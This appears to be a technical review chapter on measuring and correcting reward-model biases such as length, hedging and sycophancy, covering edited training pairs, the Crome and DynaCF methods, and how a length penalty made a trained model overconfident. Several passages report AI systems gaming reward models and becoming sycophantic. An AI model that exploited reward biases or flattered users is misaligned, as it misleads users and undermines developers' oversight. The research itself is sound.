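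Adjusting for a mediator can also introduce a new bias. Suppose a rewriter shortens a set of responses and keeps the hedges mainly in medical answers, where they are essential. The responses that kept their hedges then also include a larger share of medical answers than those that lost them. If the reward model is more sensitive to length in medical answers, the regression may attribute that difference to hedging. A factorial design avoids this because the experimenter, not the rewriter, decides which versions contain hedges.

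### A balance table for training pairs

A balance table compares the average off-target features of the chosen and rejected responses. Puri and Prakash (2026) include one in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, which tests whether a reward model that learns to prefer harmful advice in one field will also prefer it in others. They trained reward models on 1,000 medical or 1,000 financial pairs in which the label favoured the harmful response. As a control, they used 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the label favoured the politer one.

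| Training set | Tokens, chosen | Tokens, rejected | Hedge words, chosen | Hedge words, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, harmful response chosen | 221.4 | 235.1 | 5.76 | 5.85 |
| Financial, harmful response chosen | 201.8 | 222.7 | 4.40 | 4.53 |
| Control, politer response chosen | 138.5 | 107.2 | 6.05 | 4.43 |

Puri and Prakash kept the harmful sets nearly balanced by setting the length and amount of hedging for each batch of responses independently of the label. They also had the language model write the sound responses in a separate pass, so that it wouldn't exaggerate their contrast with the harmful ones.

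Before this training, a Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful response in 799 test pairs from eight fields. It did so in 87.6% of them after training on the medical pairs and in 97.6% after training on the financial pairs. A learned preference for long or hedged text can't explain the change, because the harmful responses in the training data were slightly shorter and contained slightly fewer hedges. A preference for short text is also unlikely to explain it, because the harmful test responses were only 2.6% shorter on average.

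The balance rules out only the features in the table as explanations. Puri and Prakash note that their harmful responses were also more reassuring, so the reward model may have learned partly to score reassuring responses higher.

The control is much less balanced. Its chosen responses are 29% longer than the rejected ones and contain 37% more hedge words. Most of the extra hedges come from the extra length, because the rates are similar, at 4.4 per 100 tokens in the chosen responses and 4.1 in the rejected ones. Exclamation marks appear in 41% of the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones. A reward model could therefore predict the control's labels from politeness, length, hedges or punctuation, and its results can't show which it learned.

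There is some evidence that the control model learned to favor hedging. On the test pairs, the correlation between the difference in hedges and the difference in score rose from 0.07 before the control training to 0.26 after it. The control model also gave the harmful response the higher score in 9.5% of the test pairs. Puri and Prakash suggest that hedging may have caused this, because the harmful test responses contained more hedge words than the sound ones (3.40 compared with 2.63). But the more polite training responses were also less specific and more reassuring, which could have had the same effect.

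The control still shows that the training procedure alone doesn't explain the preference for harm. It used the same procedure and the same number of pairs as the harmful sets, and the resulting model nearly always preferred sound advice. A control balanced for length and hedging would be a stricter test, because the reward model could not have used either to learn the labels. To measure the effect of politeness itself, an experimenter could write polite and neutral versions of each answer, with and without hedges, and keep all four the same length.

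Chosen and rejected responses can also match on average but differ within pairs. In the one control pair that Puri and Prakash print, the rejected response hedges more, with phrases such as "might be useful" and "in many cases". Experimenters should therefore also report how often the chosen response has more of each feature than the rejected one.

### Length and sycophancy

Factors outside the main four can also change with them. Lamparth and colleagues measured the relationship between length and sycophancy using a public dataset of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. They analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. An LLM judge had labelled whether each response endorsed the poster's behaviour. The dataset also contains each model's separate one-word verdict on whether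 the poster was at fault.

The table shows the difference in character count between responses with and without each sign of sycophancy. Each successive row adjusts for more of the other differences between the responses.

| Adjusted for | Response endorses the author | Separate verdict excuses the author |
|---|---|---|
| Model | −73.3 | +9.3 |
| Model and post | −124.5 | −15.0 |
| Model, post and the other label | −128.7 | +16.7 |

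Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter after adjustment for the model and the post, with a 95% confidence interval of 108.9 to 140.0 characters. Adjusting for the post increased the estimate considerably, which shows why it helps to compare responses to the same prompt.

The verdicts had no reliable relationship with length, and the sign of the estimate depended on the adjustment. This is not surprising, because the models gave the verdicts in answer to a separate question. The two labels agreed on only 72.1% of responses, so whether sycophancy and length appear related depends on which measure is used.

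One possible explanation is that disagreement takes more words. The researchers who released the dataset found that sycophantic responses mentioned the other person's point of view less often. But the relationship between length and sycophancy is observational, so it doesn't show that shortening a response makes it more sycophantic, and it may not hold in other settings. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which a language model that learned to exploit a reward model's preference for long responses also became more sycophantic.

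The relationship could still distort a test of length. If a reward model added 1 point for endorsing the user and ignored length, comparing short with long responses to these posts would make it appear to reward brevity. A length edit could cause the same problem by shortening "I understand why you left, but your sister had planned this for months" to "I understand why you left." When editing advice about personal conflicts, the experimenter should therefore have someone label each version for endorsement without seeing the other, and reject edits that change the label.

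## Training on edited pairs and checking the trained model

Developers can use edited pairs to change a reward model as well as test it. If the model favours padding, for example, they can add edited pairs to the training data or use them to decide how much weight to give each existing pair.

### Three ways to use an edited pair

| Use | Label | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the feature | The version with the feature is worse | To subtract points for the feature |
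| Ignore the feature | The two versions tie | To give both versions the same score |
| Reweight existing pairs | The original pair keeps its label but counts for less if an edit easily changes the result | To rely more on pairs that don't depend on the feature |

The first two uses have different stopping points. Suppose the two versions are equal in substance and the reward model adds b points for bullet points. If the label always says that the version with bullet points is worse, the Bradley–Terry training loss (the quantity that training tries to minimise) is

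log(1 + e^b).

This loss keeps falling as b falls, so training pushes b below zero and the reward model starts to dislike bullet points. With a tie label, the loss is

½ log(1 + e^b) + ½ log(1 + e^−b),

which is smallest when b = 0.

Neither result is right if people have a real preference. If raters choose the version with the feature in a share q of the pairs, and the labels follow their choices, the loss is smallest at b = log(q / (1 − q)). So b should be about +2.2 for a feature that raters choose 90% of the time, and about −0.7 for one they choose 34% of the time. Ratings of the edited pairs are therefore better labels than a fixed rule, if the developer can afford them. The ratings should cover each kind of task.

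Reweighting is the most cautious use of edited responses. It doesn't set a target score for them, so it can't directly train the model to penalize something new. But it can't help much if nearly every pair in the dataset has the same problem.

### Penalising the feature in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the first use. They searched the Skywork training data for pairs in which neither response had the feature, then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. They labeled the original chosen response as better than the rewrite. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per factor and used them to continue training the four reward models from their audit. For structure and jargon, they mixed in 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena so that the new data would not differ too much from natural data.

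Average miscalibration over the five factors fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and the raters' skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The results varied widely by factor. All changes below are in percentage points.

| Factor | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
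| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The whole improvement comes from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration rose by an average of 1.7 points across the other three factors, but none of those three changes is statistically clear. A paired analysis might narrow the intervals, which treat the results before and after training as separate samples even though they come from the same pairs.

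Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both rises to overcorrection, which fits how they labelled the pairs. The labels trained the reward models to dislike both features, but the models already favoured these features no more than raters did, so the training moved the models away from the raters' preferences. A developer should therefore compare the reward model with raters before deciding to penalise a feature.

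The length skew fell from 60.1% to about 45%, closing more than half of the gap with the raters' 33.7%. Miscalibration hardly changed, so the reward models chose the longer version less often without clearly getting better at predicting which pairs raters would want shortened. Noise in the raters' majority votes may have hidden some improvement.

#### What the training pairs compare

The new pairs don't isolate the factor, because the two responses differ in quality as well. Suppose the chosen response leads the rejected one by g points on quality, and the edit adds b points to the rejected one. The training loss is then

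log(1 + e^−(g − b)).

Training can reduce this loss by lowering b or by raising g, and a one-point change in either has the same effect. Some of the training therefore just strengthens the reward model's existing preference for the chosen response.

These pairs also correct the bias more weakly than pairs of a response and its own edited version. In the earlier conflict pair, the chosen response has a 2-point lead in quality and the rejected response gets a 0.8-point bonus for bullet points. The reward model already gives the chosen response a 77% chance of winning, so training on this pair changes little. If the rejected response were paired with its own edited version, quality would cancel and the unedited version would have only a 31% chance of winning, so the gradient on b would be about three times as large.

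An advantage of this design is that the label is probably right even if the added feature does no harm, because the chosen response was better to begin with. Labeling an edited response worse than its own original would be wrong whenever the feature helps the reader.

A balanced set would keep that advantage without teaching a dislike. For each original pair, the developer could add the feature to the rejected response in one copy and to the chosen response in another, and label the chosen response as better in both. If the feature is worth b points, the two losses are

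log(1 + e^−(g − b)) + log(1 + e^−(g + b)),

and for any given g their sum is smallest at b = 0. The feature appears equally often in winners and losers, like the genre words in Kaushik and colleagues' revised film reviews.

The balanced set would also stop a reward model from learning to penalise any trace of GPT-4o's rewriting. This could happen with Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, where GPT-4o's rewrites are always the rejected responses. Their audit would not detect it, because GPT-4o wrote both versions of every test pair and a general penalty would cancel out.

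They also trained reward models on 1,500 pairs covering length, jargon and vagueness together. The improvements were similar to those from training on each factor separately, but RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9% on average. The RewardBench averages hardly changed when the models were trained on one factor at a time. They did not train a language model with any of the retrained reward models.

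### Crome: editing quality and labelling ties

Bharadwaj and colleagues had to name each unwanted feature in advance. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduced a method called Crome that edits the qualities a response should have, such as accuracy and relevance, and needs no list of surface features. It works as follows:

1. **List the qualities.** A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, names the qualities that matter for the task.
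2. **Edit one quality at a time.** Gemini improves one quality of a weaker answer or damages one quality of a stronger answer. The label favours the better version.
3. **Make neutral pairs.** Two answers, from either the original data or the edited pairs, go with an unrelated question, and the label says that they tie.
4. **Filter.** Only pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about stay in the training set.
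5. **Train.** The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss for the original and quality-edited pairs, plus the tie loss for the neutral ones. (The paper prints the tie loss with the wrong sign, presumably a misprint.)

The neutral pairs control for side effects of the quality edits. When Gemini edits an explanation of why bread goes stale to make it clearer, it may also make it longer. If the two versions are paired with the bread question, the label favours the clearer one. If the same two versions are paired with the question of who wrote *Hamlet*, neither answers it, so the label is a tie. The difference in length is the same in both cases, so length alone can't explain the labels.

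The reward model could still satisfy both labels by learning to score all irrelevant answers alike while continuing to reward length in relevant ones. Some of the ties are also questionable. For example, an answer containing instructions for a weapon is worse than a refusal, whatever the question.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training on the UltraFeedback data and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with responses to other prompts. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench. A pairwise model compares two responses directly, while a scoring model gives each one a number.

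| Reward model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, scoring | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scoring | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, scoring | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Crome had the best average in every row, mainly because it beat RRM by 6 to 12 points on safety and by 1 to 10 on reasoning. It scored slightly below RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six rows, and on difficult chat in three. Better judgement of quality could explain this pattern just as well as reduced reliance on surface features. Some of that judgement may come from Gemini, whose edits give the reward model examples of good and bad answers. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote the edits, Crome's lead over RRM for the pairwise Gemma-2-9B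 model shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points.

The altered inputs in *reWordBench* test robustness more directly. The pairwise Gemma-2-9B model trained with Crome was more accurate than its rivals on 21 of the 23 alterations tested. Relative to RewardBench, its accuracy fell by 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%, so most of its lead already existed on the original inputs.

Srivastava and colleagues also compared different kinds of neutral pair. Every kind did better than quality edits alone. Pairs with unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench. Rewriting the rejected answer to match the content of the chosen one, then labelling the two as a tie, did best on *reWordBench*. Simple paraphrases are riskier because the tie label is wrong if the paraphrase loses a fact. Pairs with unrelated questions avoid this because they need no further rewriting.

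In a final test, a language model wrote several answers to each prompt, and Crome and an ordinary reward model each picked the best one, a method called best-of-N. With 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 rated Crome's pick better in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's better in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 favors some formats over others, so human raters would have been a better check.

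### DynaCF: weighting pairs by their sensitivity to edits

*DynaCF* takes the third approach. Before training, it uses fixed rules to edit only the chosen response in each pair, for example by removing Markdown, cutting repetition or replacing confident phrases with neutral ones. During training, the current reward model scores the original pair and its edited versions, and the size of the score changes determines how much the original pair counts.

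Let m be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let mₖ be the same difference after edit k. For K edits, the sensitivity is

s = (average of |m − mₖ|) + μ × (share of edits for which mₖ < 0),

where μ sets the extra penalty when the edited response loses. The pair's weight is

w = max(0.1, 1 − s),

and training multiplies the pair's Bradley–Terry loss by w.

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.5, so m = 0.5. The chosen response scores 1.4 without its Markdown and 1.9 without its repetition, which changes the difference to −0.1 and 0.4 respectively. The average change from m is 0.35, and the edited response scores below the rejected one in one of the two cases. If μ is 0.5, then s = 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the pair gets 0.4 of its usual weight.

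Qwen reward models of two sizes, trained on the human-labelled dataset HelpSteer3, gave these results:

| Test | 4B, ordinary | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, ordinary | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 91.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 74.4% | 78.2% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| RewardBench | 83.2% | 85.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% |

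The hard score rose and the easy score barely moved, so the reward models did not simply learn the opposite preference, for short, plain answers. They still chose the wrong answer in about half the hard comparisons. The larger model gained little on the last two tests, and the paper gives no margins of error. Scoring the edited responses raised the cost of training by 12 to 13%.

With weights based on sensitivities measured only once, before training, the 4B model had a hard score of 38.5%, worse than with ordinary training. The reward model has not yet learned to judge responses at that point, so its sensitivities can't be used to identify which pairs it will later get right for the wrong reasons. Updating the sensitivities more often steadily improved the results.

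Another experiment added a Bradley–Terry loss on the edited pairs. The average over the three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% with a small weight on that loss, and to 73.8% with a larger weight. The paper concludes that edits work better as probes than as training examples. But the edited chosen response was presumably still labeled as better than the rejected one, so the experiment didn't test ties or pairs in which the response with the feature is labeled as worse.

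The formula has some weaknesses:

- **It counts some losses as flips when nothing flipped.** If the reward model already scores the chosen response too low, mₖ can be negative simply because m was. The pair then counts for less, although it is one that the reward model needs to learn from.
- **It depends on the scale of the scores.** An average change of 0.9 points pushes the weight to its minimum, whether the reward model's scores usually differ by 1 point or by 10.
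- **It trusts the edits.** In ordinary chat, an edited response passes the check if it shares at least 55% of its tokens with the original, so an edit could delete an important fact and still pass. If the score then falls for a good reason, the pair loses weight anyway.

The rules also never edit the rejected response, so they can't reveal whether its appearance affects the comparison.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

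A better reward model is only a means to a better language model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens to a language model when its reward for one factor changes. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, using a Skywork reward model and a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

The experiment used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each value, each using a different random seed. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens subtracts 8 points. The table shows how the results changed as λ rose from 0 to 8.

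| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

In the third row, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change, and there was no statistically significant change in sycophancy. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed the same when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the changes.

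Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because correcting one bias increased another. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedges, which add words, and that reward models already tend to score confident text higher. That would explain the rise in confidence, but the loss of accuracy may have another cause. A model trained to be brief might leave out facts or steps that would have led it to the right answer. Repeating the experiment with a reward model that doesn't penalise hedges could separate these explanations.

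#### What carries over to edited pairs

This experiment used a penalty rather than a text edit, but training a reward model on pairs in which the longer version is always worse would also reduce the reward for length. A language model could therefore respond in the same way. The language models that Kim and colleagues trained with length-edited data gave answers about half as long, which raises the same concern about confidence.

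Edited pairs can be more selective than a length penalty, which lowers the reward by the same amount for every token. Under the penalty, dropping a useful fact raises the reward as much as dropping filler of the same length. An editor can shorten a response while keeping every claim and every hedge, and a reward model trained on such pairs should be less likely to favour confident answers. Lamparth and colleagues did not test this. Careless edits could make the problem worse. If the editor drops hedges while shortening, and the label favours the short version, the pairs directly train the reward model to give hedged responses lower scores.

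### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, such as RewardBench or a set of edited pairs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a check can't distinguish removing a bias from moving it. They classify the outcome by comparing two language models, one trained with the original reward model and one with the corrected version:

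| Change in true quality | Other surface factors unchanged | Another surface factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Same | No effect | Substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The proof uses a simple reward model that adds up three properties of a response, which we can call length, confidence and quality. People care only about quality. The correction removes length from the sum, and the three properties are uncorrelated in the test set.

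The same corrected reward model can then train different language models. In one model's writing, longer answers may also be more confident, while another model's longer answers may be worse. Reinforcement learning favours answers that score well but holds the model near its original behaviour. When the reward for length disappears, anything that tended to come with length therefore becomes less common too. In the proof, removing length changes average confidence by

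−(correlation of length and confidence) / β

and average quality by

−(correlation of length and quality) / β,

where β measures how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. With β = 1, four starting models give four outcomes:

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
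| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so every score calculated from the test set is the same. Adding more test responses of the same kind, or knowing the true quality of each one, wouldn't help tell the rows apart. Confidence rose in the penalty experiment, as the formula predicts if the model's longer answers were less confident.

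The proof shows that these outcomes are possible, but not that they are common. It also relies on the test responses differing from those the starting model generates. If the test responses come from that model, a developer who knows β can estimate the outcome by giving more weight to the responses that training would favour. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely generates.

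A second theorem is that measuring quality and the other surface factors in both trained models is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from how the outcomes are defined. True quality is difficult to measure in practice, so a developer has to rely on substitutes such as factual accuracy or human ratings.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to show a clean success. Twelve reported better quality in the trained model's outputs but didn't report all the other factors that might have changed. This missing evidence doesn't mean the corrections failed.

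They also retested a published length correction. Across all responses to AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. The same-prompt result matters more for training, because a language model can change its answer but not the prompt.

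### A checklist for the trained model

The following checklist adapts Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations to edited pairs.

1. **Compare the outputs of two language models.** Train one with the original reward model and one with the retrained version, keeping all other settings the same. Best-of-N is a cheaper test. One language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, each reward model picks its favourite, and the developer compares the two sets of picks.

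2. **Measure factors that the edits did not target.** Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy. For the factors discussed here, useful measures are words and claims per answer, the share of answers with lists or bold text, hedges on right and wrong answers, and refusals of harmless and harmful requests.

3. **Measure quality without the reward model.** Questions with known answers are the simplest choice, but they should include some that the model answers in its own words. A multiple-choice exam would have missed the loss of accuracy caused by the length penalty.

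4. **Report the spread of the scores before and after retraining.** Doubling every score leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on training as halving β, so the language model moves further from its starting point. A change in its behaviour could come from the larger scores and not from the correction. It also helps to subtract each prompt's average score before measuring how strongly the reward model favours a factor.

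5. **Repeat the test with a second starting model from a different family.** The proof reached four outcomes by changing nothing but the starting model.

Suppose a developer retrains a reward model to disfavour padding and finds these invented results:

| Measure in the outputs | Original reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 240 | 180 |
| Correct answers | 60% | 60% |
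| Wrong answers that contain a hedge | 40% | 22% |
| Answers with lists | 35% | 36% |

The answers are shorter and equally accurate, but far fewer of the wrong ones include a warning to the reader. This is substitution with no loss of quality if the developer counts hedging as a surface factor, but quality has fallen if it includes warning readers about doubtful claims. The developer should decide how to classify hedging before seeing the results.

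Small changes also need a margin of error. Measuring several factors raises the risk of a false alarm, but Lamparth and colleagues would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real substitution.

Even a thorough check covers only the factors it measures. If the developer measures length, format, hedging, refusals and sycophancy, and none of the last four changes, the model may still have started to use more jargon or sound more reassuring. Lamparth and colleagues therefore say passing the test certifies only "no substitution within the measured panel".
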